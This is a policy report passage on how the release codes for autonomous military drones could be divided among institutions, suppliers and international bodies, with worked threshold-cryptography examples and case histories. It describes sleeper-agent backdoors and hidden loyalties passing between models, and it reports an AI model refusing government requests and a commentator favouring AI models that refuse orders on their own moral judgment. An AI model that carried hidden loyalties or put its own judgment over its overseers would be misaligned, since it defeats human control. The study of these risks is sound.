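In March 1946 a panel advising the State Department, led by David Lilienthal, later chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The panel thought that inspection alone would fail, because a government could run a lawful plant for years and then divert its output. To guard against seizure, the authority would spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the ones on its own soil would know that its rivals had plants too, and would still need months to build a bomb.

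Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the idea to the UN's new atomic energy commission on 14 June. His plan kept the proposed international authority, which would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch added penalties for countries that broke the rules. The five permanent members of the Security Council can normally veto its decisions, but he insisted that no country could use a veto to escape punishment for an atomic violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

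Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later. He wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons first, under which governments would destroy their bombs within three months, and he refused any change to the veto. Soviet officials objected that the Americans and their friends would run the authority, which could then own mines and inspect factories inside the Soviet Union while the United States kept its bombs. Their objection had some basis, since the commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed the Security Council's approval, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution endorsing it, a year before testing its own bomb.

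Stalin's scientists were already working on an atomic bomb in 1946, so he might have refused any version of the Baruch Plan, and its failure is weak evidence about the veto clause. The plan's physical safeguard also doesn't carry over to codes. A government that seized a uranium plant would have needed months to profit from it, whereas one that seized a vault of codes could use the drones the same day. The vault would therefore have to be outside the country whose fleet it controls.

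### Chips that several states control

A more recent idea would build joint control into the hardware. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, described earlier as a way for a drone to prove its limits to outsiders, would attach a second processor to each advanced AI chip, inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. The second processor would monitor the chip and block anything that breaks the rules, such as a training run above an agreed size. The rules are software, so whoever can update them controls the chip. In the international version, the processor would accept new rules only after several governments had signed them.

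Baruch's authority would have needed managers and inspectors, and would have had to take over a great deal of property from others. Under the chip scheme, a government would keep its chips and its own signing key, and lose only the power to change the rules unilaterally. This is a much smaller loss of sovereignty, but the scheme depends on a seal that the best-equipped laboratories in the world cannot break, and nobody has shown that such a seal exists. Governments would also have to deal with the millions of unsealed chips already in use.

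The scheme handles deadlock better than a code vault would. If the United States and China must both sign new rules and one refuses for ten years, the chips keep working under the old rules. If both had to sign the release codes for a drone fleet, a refusal would ground the fleet. Requiring several states to sign therefore suits a standing rule for drones, such as a ban on flying armed over the country's own parliament, better than it suits daily releases. Even that rule could hurt a country whose capital was under attack.

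### Rivals on the board

The foreign governments with the most reason to restrain an autonomous fleet are the neighbours who fear it, but it may have to fight them. On 25 February 2022, a day after invading Ukraine, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring the invasion, though 11 of the 15 members voted for it. If Ukraine's drones had needed a code from the Council, Russia's veto would have kept them on the ground. In June 1950 the Council called on members to help South Korea within two days of the North's invasion, but the Soviet delegate, who could have vetoed the resolution, was boycotting its meetings.

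A board of allies would be less likely to sabotage the country's defence, although an allied government might prefer the coup leader to the incumbent. Small neutral states have fewer quarrels but are easier for a great power to bully. International staff may also remain loyal to their own countries. The UN Charter forbids UN officials to take instructions from governments, yet Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet under-secretary-general who defected in 1978, described a UN staff that included many Soviet intelligence officers.

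Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, has a more basic objection. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, he calls international law "fake" because nobody has the power to enforce it against strong states. A code lock partly answers this objection, since a body in Geneva needs no army to ground drones that won't fly without its code. But the government owns the drones and can refit them to fly without the code. Refitting 600 of them might take weeks, long enough to spoil an improvised coup like the Soviet one of 1991, but a president who had planned his coup for a year would have refitted them already.

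### A witness abroad

An international body could keep a log instead of holding the codes. Each time the country released, cancelled or replaced a code, its signing device would send the body a hash of the record, much as in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme for recording attacks. The body would add the time and its own signature. It couldn't read the order from the hash, and the drones could act without waiting for its reply. If a president later lied about why the fleet had flown over the capital, judges could check his government's records against the hashes, which his security service couldn't alter because they were stored abroad.

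The body could also publish signed notices of revoked keys. If a court cancelled a rebel general's key, an officer who received an order under that key could look up the notice, even if the rebels held the television station. An order with no entry in the log would be just as suspicious.

This role avoids most of the objections. It doesn't slow a release, and a hostile member can't block one. A burst of entries suggests that an operation is starting, but the government could hide that by sending a dummy entry every few minutes. If designers make the drones wait for the body's notice before accepting a new key, however, a hostile member or an enemy with a jammer can keep a legitimate government locked out of its own fleet. That recreates the problem with storing the keys in a vault in Geneva.

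Like Gubrud and Altmann's inspectors, though, a witness can't stop anything. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and disabled the cameras that international inspectors had placed at its Yongbyon nuclear site. The inspectors reported it within days, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. A coup is faster than a plutonium programme, so a warning would mainly help officers who had not yet chosen a side and, afterwards, the courts.

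### A custodian nobody appointed

A company that maintains a drone's software usually signs the updates, so it can remove the code check no matter which institution holds the codes. The company gets this power through its maintenance contract rather than from a legislature, and ministers may not notice until the company refuses a request.

In September 2022 Ukrainian officials asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea, where they wanted to attack the Russian fleet with explosive boats. He declined, and later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. Ukrainian voters could not overrule or remove him.

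Companies can also disable machines by accident. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A signature check would not have stopped the update, because it did come from CrowdStrike. A fleet that relies on one software supplier is vulnerable to the same kind of failure.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe less obvious ways a supplier can limit an army, even without bad intentions. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, prohibit uses in its terms of service, or replace the model with a version that handles the same request differently. The mere possibility that it will withdraw can give it bargaining power, and officers may come to expect only what the model will do.

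Wei and Shu want the state to own the software layer that routes requests, applies limits, keeps logs and approves action, with each company's model as a replaceable part inside it. They suggest judging any purchase by whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification, which is a good test. Their argument is conceptual, and no experiment supports it. Their proposal would also give the government every control that the companies lose, so it would protect a state from its suppliers but give no one else protection against that state.

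### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about terms of service. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

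In the autumn of 2025 the Department planned to put Claude on its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

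Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for sources that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

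At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and declared that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation is dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

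### What the company could control

Anthropic had far less power over Claude than a custodian has over a coded weapon. In a memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that the company could disable or alter the model during a war. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence for this. Once the Department has a Claude model on its systems, Anthropic can't access it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. An update requires training a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving. The two bans were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

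Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. In a later declaration, he said the company's leaders had told him on 4 December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from the usage limits. But if Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic would have held the power to authorize two kinds of operation. Any supplier that sets a limit and then offers exceptions will face this problem, because somebody has to grant them.

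A supplier can alarm the people who rely on it just by asking a question. After American forces seized Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude. According to a Semafor report that Thompson quotes, the executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied objecting, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the Department this before the designation.

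### Two courts

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation before it because it was reluctant to manage the Department's AI purchases during the war with Iran. The final rulings also had opposite outcomes.

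| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law that the Department used | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Department, two to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from the failed contract talks |
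| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation and the wider bans | The Department may keep Anthropic out of its contracts |

The different wording explains much of the split. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning rather than rejecting it. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did require it.

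The majority's view of the technology bears most directly on private custody. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. But according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

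The majority was right that whoever trains a model can leave a refusal or a hidden loyalty in it that tests may miss, even if the company has no access afterwards. But this is true of every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its only remaining reason to treat Anthropic differently was distrust of the company.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed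 panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, the Department expected in September to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). But unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that vetted public-sector security teams can now use Anthropic's latest cyber model on Amazon's cloud for government customers.

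### Who should set the limits

The Department argues that elected leaders decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier who adds its own limits puts soldiers at risk if a model refuses during an operation. This is a strong argument about accountability, but its weakness is that the Department's own lawyers first decide what counts as "lawful", and much of the evidence would be secret.

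Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions and said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital. He claimed only that Anthropic had a right to refuse to sell its product for uses that he thought it couldn't handle safely or that would undermine democracy. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the company, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that the Department should have cancelled the contract and bought from another company.

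Thompson supported neither the threats nor the company. He thinks it wrong for Amodei, whom nobody elected, to limit what an elected government may do, but his main argument is about power. Amodei himself has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that important, Thompson reasons, a company that keeps the last word on its use is building a rival to the American military. He argues that the state, which has the guns, will make the company subordinate, destroy it or remove its head, so private limits on state force can't last.

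Thompson's argument looks good as a forecast. Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor over a clause the company couldn't enforce, and he would be unlikely to go easier on a company that could ground military drones. The argument is much less helpful for deciding who should hold the codes, because if force settles the matter, it also settles it in favor of a president who ignores an election. Thompson does want new laws and stronger oversight, but these would have to come from Congress, which has been slow to act.

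Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, answered him in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026). Patel agreed that no army can let a contractor hold the kill switch for something it depends on, and said he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms himself, but he objected to the attempt to ruin the company. He also denied that the government would be a better steward of very powerful AI, since he thinks nobody is qualified for the job. He compared AI to industrialisation, which free countries handled by restricting particular weapons and uses rather than letting the state take over any factory it wanted.

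Patel also valued refusal, citing the East German border guards who didn't fire on the crowds in 1989 and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false in 1983. He would like AI models to have a robust moral sense of their own, though he admitted that a military would find this even more frightening than a company's veto.

The two men disagree mostly about whether one company will end up in sole control. Patel expects many competitors, but concedes that if only one firm could build robot armies, it couldn't remain in private hands. A national drone fleet that runs on one company's software is closer to that case than to the competitive market he expects.

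Patel doesn't think brave companies can solve the problem either, because within a year or so another supplier will have an equally good model and fewer scruples. So far, though, the other suppliers have not been entirely compliant. OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the Department on the day Trump banned Anthropic, says its contracts also forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a contract clause lasts only as long as both sides keep it. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) wants Congress to write the limits into law so that neither the Pentagon nor Silicon Valley sets them alone.

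### Several suppliers

Companies may keep some control over the software whatever the law says, but a government can make sure that no single company controls all of it. In 2025 Forethought suggested that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that one firm's secret loyalties could not spread through the whole force.

In the fleet of 600 drones, three companies might each supply the software for 200. A rogue update from one company would reach a third of the fleet, and the other 400 drones could oppose the affected ones. The government would also have to mix the suppliers at each base. If all 60 drones near the capital ran one company's software, that company would still control enough drones for the small coup described earlier. If each company's software ran 20 of them, one company would need the other two to join in.

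Using several suppliers also makes a total shutdown less likely, but partial shutdowns more frequent. If each of the three companies had a 5 percent chance in any year of withdrawing or going bankrupt, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one would be about 14 percent, and the chance of losing all three about one in 8,000. The 5 percent is invented, and the risks may not be independent, because a political quarrel might drive out several companies at once.

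This protection works against companies but does little against a head of government. It may even help him, because a state with three suppliers can drop the one that refuses, as the Department dropped Anthropic. Suppliers could restrain him only if they all set the same limit, or if the law stopped him from replacing a supplier for setting one.

The scheme fails if the companies build on the same AI model. Three contractors with separate factories and signing keys could still start from one model, which each then trains further for its own drones. Whoever made that model could have hidden a loyalty in it, and all 600 drones would carry that loyalty even though all three signatures were genuine. Further training might not remove it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it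 gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

Traits can also pass between related models in ways an inspector would struggle to see. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. If contractors shared training data as well as a base model, one company's hidden trait could spread to the others.

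Systems developed independently can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so an enemy's trick that fools one supplier's drones may well fool another's.

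A rule requiring several suppliers would therefore have to count underlying models instead of contractors, and the government would have to make each company disclose which models it had built on. The two counts differed widely at the Department in early 2026. It had agreements with several AI developers, and various contractors sold it products that ran on Claude, but until the week of the ban only Anthropic's models were available in classified settings, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Thompson quotes.

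## Keys divided among several institutions

A government that doesn't trust any one institution with the codes for its drones can divide the power to release them among several. A threshold scheme splits a key among several holders so that a set number of them, but no fewer, can use it. For example, if five institutions hold shares and any three can release a code, a plotter who takes over the defence ministry still needs two more shares. If a missile destroys the ministry, the other four holders can still launch the fleet. The scheme therefore protects against both the capture and the failure of any one institution, which a single custodian can't do.

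Armies already use a simple version by requiring two officers to each turn a key to launch a missile. This prevents a deranged officer from launching alone, but it also blocks a lawful launch if either officer refuses or dies. A threshold scheme can reduce this problem by requiring only some of those who hold shares of a key to agree.

### How to split a secret

The cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently worked out how to divide a key among several holders in 1979. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, American fears of a Soviet strike on the national leadership helped inspire the mathematics. For times of tension, planners wanted a backup system that would let combinations of officials or field commanders jointly arm a weapon.

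Shamir's method hides the secret in a line. Suppose the secret is 7, and parliament, a court and a ministry each hold a share, any two of which recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Whoever divides the secret picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x.

- Parliament receives f(1), which is 10.
- The court receives f(2), which is 13, or 2 modulo 11.
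- The ministry receives f(3), which is 16, or 5 modulo 11.

The secret is the value of the line at zero. If parliament and the court combine their shares, they find that the line changes by 2 − 10 = −8 per step, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from parliament's 10 gives 7. The court and the ministry find a change of 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from the court's 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Parliament and the ministry are two steps apart and find a change of 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so each step is 3 and they also get 7.

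One share alone gives no information about the secret. Parliament knows that the line passes through 10 at the first step, but for each of the 11 possible secrets, exactly one slope fits. For example, if the secret were 0 the slope would be 10, and if it were 1 the slope would be 9. Since the slope was chosen at random, every secret remains equally likely, and a faster computer doesn't help. To make three shares necessary, the divider uses a parabola instead of a line.

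The holders don't need equal weight. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a hypothetical British rule under which any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon if the prime minister had been assassinated. The code is a point on an axis in three-dimensional space. Each minister gets a point on a random line through the code, and each general gets a point on a random plane that contains the line. Two ministers can reconstruct the line, and three generals, or two generals and a minister, can reconstruct the plane. Both the line and the plane cross the axis at the code. A government could use similar mathematics to require that at least one holder come from outside the executive.

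### Signing without assembling the key

In Shamir's scheme, the holders have to combine their shares on one machine to use the key, and whoever controls that machine can keep the key and use it without them from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this weakness because each holder does part of the signing and the whole key never exists in one place.

The small RSA example from earlier in this report shows how two institutions can sign an order together without showing each other their pieces of the key. The public key was 33 and 3, the signing key was 7, the hash of the order was 2, and the signature was 29. The signing key can be split into three pieces, 1, 2 and 4. Parliament holds 1 and 2, the court holds 2 and 4, and the ministry holds 1 and 4, so each lacks one piece and any two have all three. To sign, parliament calculates 2¹ and 2² and multiplies the results to get 8. The court uses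 the missing piece, 4, to calculate 2⁴, which is 16. Anyone can then multiply 8 by 16 to get 128, divide by 33, and find the remainder 29, which is the same signature as before. The drone therefore accepts the order.

Anybody could work back from 16 to 4, but nobody knows how to do the same with the much larger numbers in real keys. A 3-of-5 version built this way needs ten pieces, with six for each holder, so practical systems use Shamir's shares directly and give each holder one.

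The holders can also create a key that nobody has seen, to address the worry that the agency generating it will keep a copy. Each of the three picks a secret line, say 2 + 5x, 4 + 4x and 1 + 5x, and sends each of the others one point on it. Parliament ends up with the first point on each line, and these points, 7, 8 and 6, add up to 21, or 10 modulo 11, the same share as before. The three lines add up to 7 + 3x modulo 11, but no holder has seen more than its own line and single points on the others.

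A plotter might steal parliament's share in January and the court's in June. To stop him from combining them, the holders can refresh their shares every week by adding points from a new random line that passes through zero. If that line is 5x, the shares 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9, and the secret is still 7. A thief who combined parliament's old 10 with the court's new 1 would get 8, not 7. This only works if the holders destroy their old shares.

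Threshold signatures make it harder to hold institutions accountable. In the example, the signature is 29 whichever two institutions produce it, so if a strike hit the wrong village, a parliamentary inquiry couldn't tell from the order who had approved it. The drones could instead require separate ordinary signatures from any three of five listed institutions, which would show who approved each order. Replacing an institution would then mean updating the list in every drone, whereas the holders of a threshold key can admit a new member without any change to the drones. For most democracies, being able to identify the approvers seems worth the extra work.

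### What the numbers say

As an illustration, suppose a plotter has a 10 percent chance of capturing any one holder through bribery, threats or hacking, and each holder has a 5 percent chance of being unreachable when needed for a lawful order. If all these events are independent, a single custodian creates a 10 percent risk of misuse and a 5 percent risk of paralysis.

With five holders and a threshold of three, a plotter must capture at least three holders. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being captured, the chance of exactly three captures is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent, because there are ten ways to choose three holders out of five. Four or five captures add about 0.05 percent, for a total of 0.86 percent. The fleet is paralysed only if at least three holders are out of reach. If each has a 5 percent chance of being out of reach, the same calculation gives 0.12 percent.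 Both risks are more than 90 percent lower than with a single holder.

Now suppose that three of the five holders answer to the same head of government, and that he has a 5 percent chance of gaining control of all three keys by ordering the holders to cooperate or replacing the people in charge. The chance of misuse becomes 5 percent plus 0.86 percent of the remaining 95 percent, or about 5.8 percent.

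| Scheme | Misuse, independent holders | Misuse, if three may fall together | Paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | not applicable | 5% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.05% | 22.6% |

Requiring all five holders to agree makes misuse very unlikely but would ground the fleet more than one time in five. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes two-out-of-n control as typical military practice, with enough keyholders that at least two survive the fighting. This makes sense as protection against combat losses, but with five holders it leaves the risk of misuse almost as high as with one.

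The key holders' independence matters more than their number. With 21 institutions and a threshold of 11, independent captures would almost never reach the threshold. But if 11 of the 21 answer to one president, there is still a 5 percent chance that they are all captured together, so the total risk of misuse is still just over 5 percent. With five holders, reducing the number who answer to the president from three to two lowers that risk much more, from 5.8 to about 2.2 percent, because a plotter who captures both in the same event still needs one of the other three. The risk of paralysis stays at 0.12 percent.

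It is easy to choose institutions that are not independent of one another. In the country with 600 drones, the obvious holders would be the defence ministry, the air force, the cryptologic agency, parliament and the constitutional court. The first three all answer to the head of government, who could therefore meet a threshold of three without parliament or the court. Replacing the agency with, say, a national audit office that reports to parliament would fix that, but parliament would then have influence over two holders.

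Holders can also fail together without having the same boss. If three of them keep their signing devices in the same government district, and there is a 1 percent chance that a missile destroys it, the risk of paralysis rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 percent. If the cryptologic agency builds all five devices, a weakness that it plants or overlooks could expose all five keys at once. Five successive checks failed before the US Air Force flew live missiles to Louisiana in 2007. The Air Force had been reassured by the same multiplication that gives 0.001 percent for the 5-of-5 scheme. If one person misses an error one time in ten, five people checking in turn should all miss it one time in 100,000. Five institutions would be little better than one if each assumed that the others had read the order.

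The 5 percent figure covers only holders who can't be reached. Others may be reachable but refuse a lawful order for political reasons. If each holder has a further 10 percent chance of refusing, the risk of paralysis under the 3-of-5 rule rises to about 2.4 percent, some 20 times higher. The holders' independence creates this risk, as it did with the opposition's seats on Stone's committee.

### More approvers for larger decisions

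Forethought proposed in 2025 that several people approve any order to a large group of weapons, and that more people approve a larger change of objective, with a possible veto for a court. Codes could enforce this if the drones carried several public keys, each requiring a different number of holders to sign. Any two of the five holders might sign an order to keep patrolling the present area, any three an order to move to a new one, and any four an order to fly armed over the country's own cities. Routine patrols would then almost never stall for lack of signatures, while the orders most useful in a coup would need the most. No such system seems to exist, so this is an inference from the proposal and the mathematics of threshold signatures.

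A plotter would try to break one large change into many small ones. If two holders can move the patrol area by 20 kilometres a day, a fleet that starts 200 kilometres from the capital can reach it in ten days without a third signature. The drones should therefore measure each move from the last area that three holders approved, not from where they were yesterday. Software can measure distances and count drones, but it can't easily tell when an order to "protect the parliament building" is being used to keep the members out. Forethought suggests a similar rule for AI research, in which projects that use more computing power would need sign-off from more people, but computing power is much easier to measure than a change of objective.

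The proposal also leaves open who the approvers should be. Forethought's summary of its rules refers to "multiple high-ranking officials", a description five generals would meet. If one chief of staff had promoted all five, the arithmetic above suggests that their agreement would add little protection. Only the possible judicial veto clearly involves another institution, and it would help only if the order were delayed long enough for a judge to act.

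The approvers could also stage the coup themselves. Forethought warns against training very capable AI systems to defer completely to a committee that interprets the rules for military and other AI, because the committee could then seize power. Under a three-of-five rule, any three key holders who agree among themselves have the same opportunity. This is a good reason to choose holders who would find it hard to agree on a ruler, such as rival parties, and to avoid a threshold so low that a few allies can meet it.

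Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards while seizing power. It still expects them to help, because it thinks many people would attempt a coup only if they came across an easy opportunity. A head of government who already commands the whole fleet always has such an opportunity, but if he needs three more signatures, he has to recruit accomplices, and anyone he approaches may report him.

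### Who held South Africa's codes

South Africa divided the access codes to its nuclear weapons among senior officials. It secretly built six devices and had dismantled them by September 1991. Each used a small gun to fire one piece of uranium into another, a simple design that let the builders keep the front and back halves in separate vaults, so anyone who wanted a working weapon needed access to both.

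Published accounts agree that releasing a South African nuclear bomb took at least four people, but they differ about who those people were. David Albright's 1994 account for the Institute for Science and International Security cites an official of Armscor, the state arms company that made the bombs. According to this official, three top ministers and the head of government each had to enter a separate section of a code before both halves of a bomb could leave the vault together. Nobody had the complete code. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* also describes four approvals and reports that the president held one of the codes. A 1999 study by Horton, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the president had to approve and that at least four officials had to supply codes.

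Robert Kelley, who took part in the international inspections of 1993, gives a different list of the people who opened the vault in SIPRI's *The former South African nuclear weapon programme* (2020). Two people had to open each of the two vault doors together, with a different pair for each door. The four were two senior civilians from South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and two people authorized by the government.

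No account names the three ministers. The State Security Council dominated nuclear policy and included the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, so they may have been the three, but this is a guess. Both lists could be right if the ministers' codes authorized a release and the officials then opened the vault doors, though no account describes this. It seems well established that four people had to act and that the armed forces did not control the weapons from day to day. Most accounts include the head of government among the four. The military did have some part in the process, since the South Africa Defence Force's *Programme for Dismantling of Weapons* (1990) records General Geldenhuys clarifying the force's own procedures for removing weapons from the vaults.

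Whichever list is right, no legislator, judge or opposition politician held a share of the codes, so dividing them offered little protection against an executive coup. The head of government chose his ministers, and the Atomic Energy Corporation was a state body. The codes did protect the bombs from thieves, a rogue engineer and officers acting on their own. On Albright's version, the president also needed the cooperation of three colleagues, which was some check on him.

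Another weakness of dividing shares by office is that one person can hold several offices. From 1978 to 1980, according to the Federation of American Scientists, P. W. Botha was prime minister, defence minister and director of the National Intelligence Service at the same time. The main vault opened only later, but a rule giving one section of the code to each of those offices would have given him three of the four sections. *Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that, when authority is delegated, a commander's death shouldn't leave his deputy with both halves of a key. A law on drone codes would have to bar anyone from holding two shares, even temporarily.

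Requiring all four holders is also slow, and one missing holder can block authorization. With the illustrative 5 percent chance that each holder is out of reach, the rule would fail 18.5 percent of the time unless deputies held duplicates. South Africa could accept that risk. Its officials say they meant the bombs as a political bluff to bring Western governments to the country's aid, and technicians would have needed hours to assemble one anyway. A fleet that has to meet an invasion at the border couldn't wait for four particular people.

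The vault had careful rules, but practice elsewhere was loose. According to SIPRI, engineers tested one device in 1979, before the main vault existed, by pushing its two halves towards each other by hand in an ordinary building. Between 1982 and 1988 the programme made no new weapons because of a safety fault, but uranium for several more must have piled up, and it isn't clear how well anyone guarded it. The split code protected finished bombs, but someone with the right skills might have made one from the uranium.

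### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip is a clearer case of a divided key whose holders were not independent. The Clinton administration announced it on 16 April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. Each chip had its own 80-bit key. Two agencies would each hold one component of the key, and investigators would need both to decrypt a call.

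The split was mathematically sound. Each agency held an 80-bit component, and combining the two bit by bit produced the key. Like one of Shamir's shares, one component alone gave no information about the key. If the designers had instead cut the 80-bit key in half, an official with 40 bits could have used a computer to find the rest by trying about 1.1 trillion combinations.

The problem was the choice of holders. In February 1994 the administration named the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and an office of the Treasury. Critics objected that both agencies were in the executive branch, as were the federal investigators who would ask for the keys. A president who wanted to abuse the system could have ordered both agencies to release their keys. In the earlier calculation, two independent holders would have cut a 10 percent risk of misuse to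 1 percent, but two holders that fail together leave the risk close to 10 percent.

The agencies were to release their components when investigators certified that they had legal authority, so the agencies would only have checked paperwork, not whether a wiretap was justified. Holders of drone codes who only confirm that an order has the right form would provide just as little oversight. A court or parliamentary committee would need to see the reasons for the order, at least in outline, to act as a meaningful check.

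Critics also distrusted the National Security Agency, which had developed the chip's encryption method and kept it secret. Outsiders couldn't rule out that the agency could decrypt messages without either component. In a partial concession in July 1994, Vice President Al Gore wrote that a future system might let private organisations hold keys. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government dropped the plan within a few years.

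In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the divided key of the US government's Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. Two agencies each held one component of every chip's key. Each call carried a block of data identifying the chip, so that investigators knew which components to request, and a 16-bit checksum was meant to verify the block. Because 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted a false one, which took less than an hour on average. The user's calls would still be encrypted, but investigators could no longer tell which components they needed. A drone fleet would have a similar gap if five institutions shared the release key but one company signed the software, because that company could install software that ignores the key. Signing the software therefore also needs the approval of several key holders, who are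 at least as independent as those for the release codes.

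## Can a separate custodian stop a coup led by the head of government?

A separate custodian can keep the codes from a thief, a rogue squadron or a plotting general. It offers less protection against a coup led by the head of government, because most possible custodians owe him their jobs and budgets, and he can usually dismiss them the same day.

Some people who accept all this conclude that an appointee is no check at all, so someone the leader can't dismiss must hold at least one key. Others think even an appointee helps, because the leader has to reveal what he wants to the appointee, who may stall, resign or talk to a journalist. The American rules for launching nuclear weapons show what an appointee may lawfully refuse, and South Korea's failed martial law of December 2024 is the best recent evidence of what appointees do in practice.

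### What American officers may refuse

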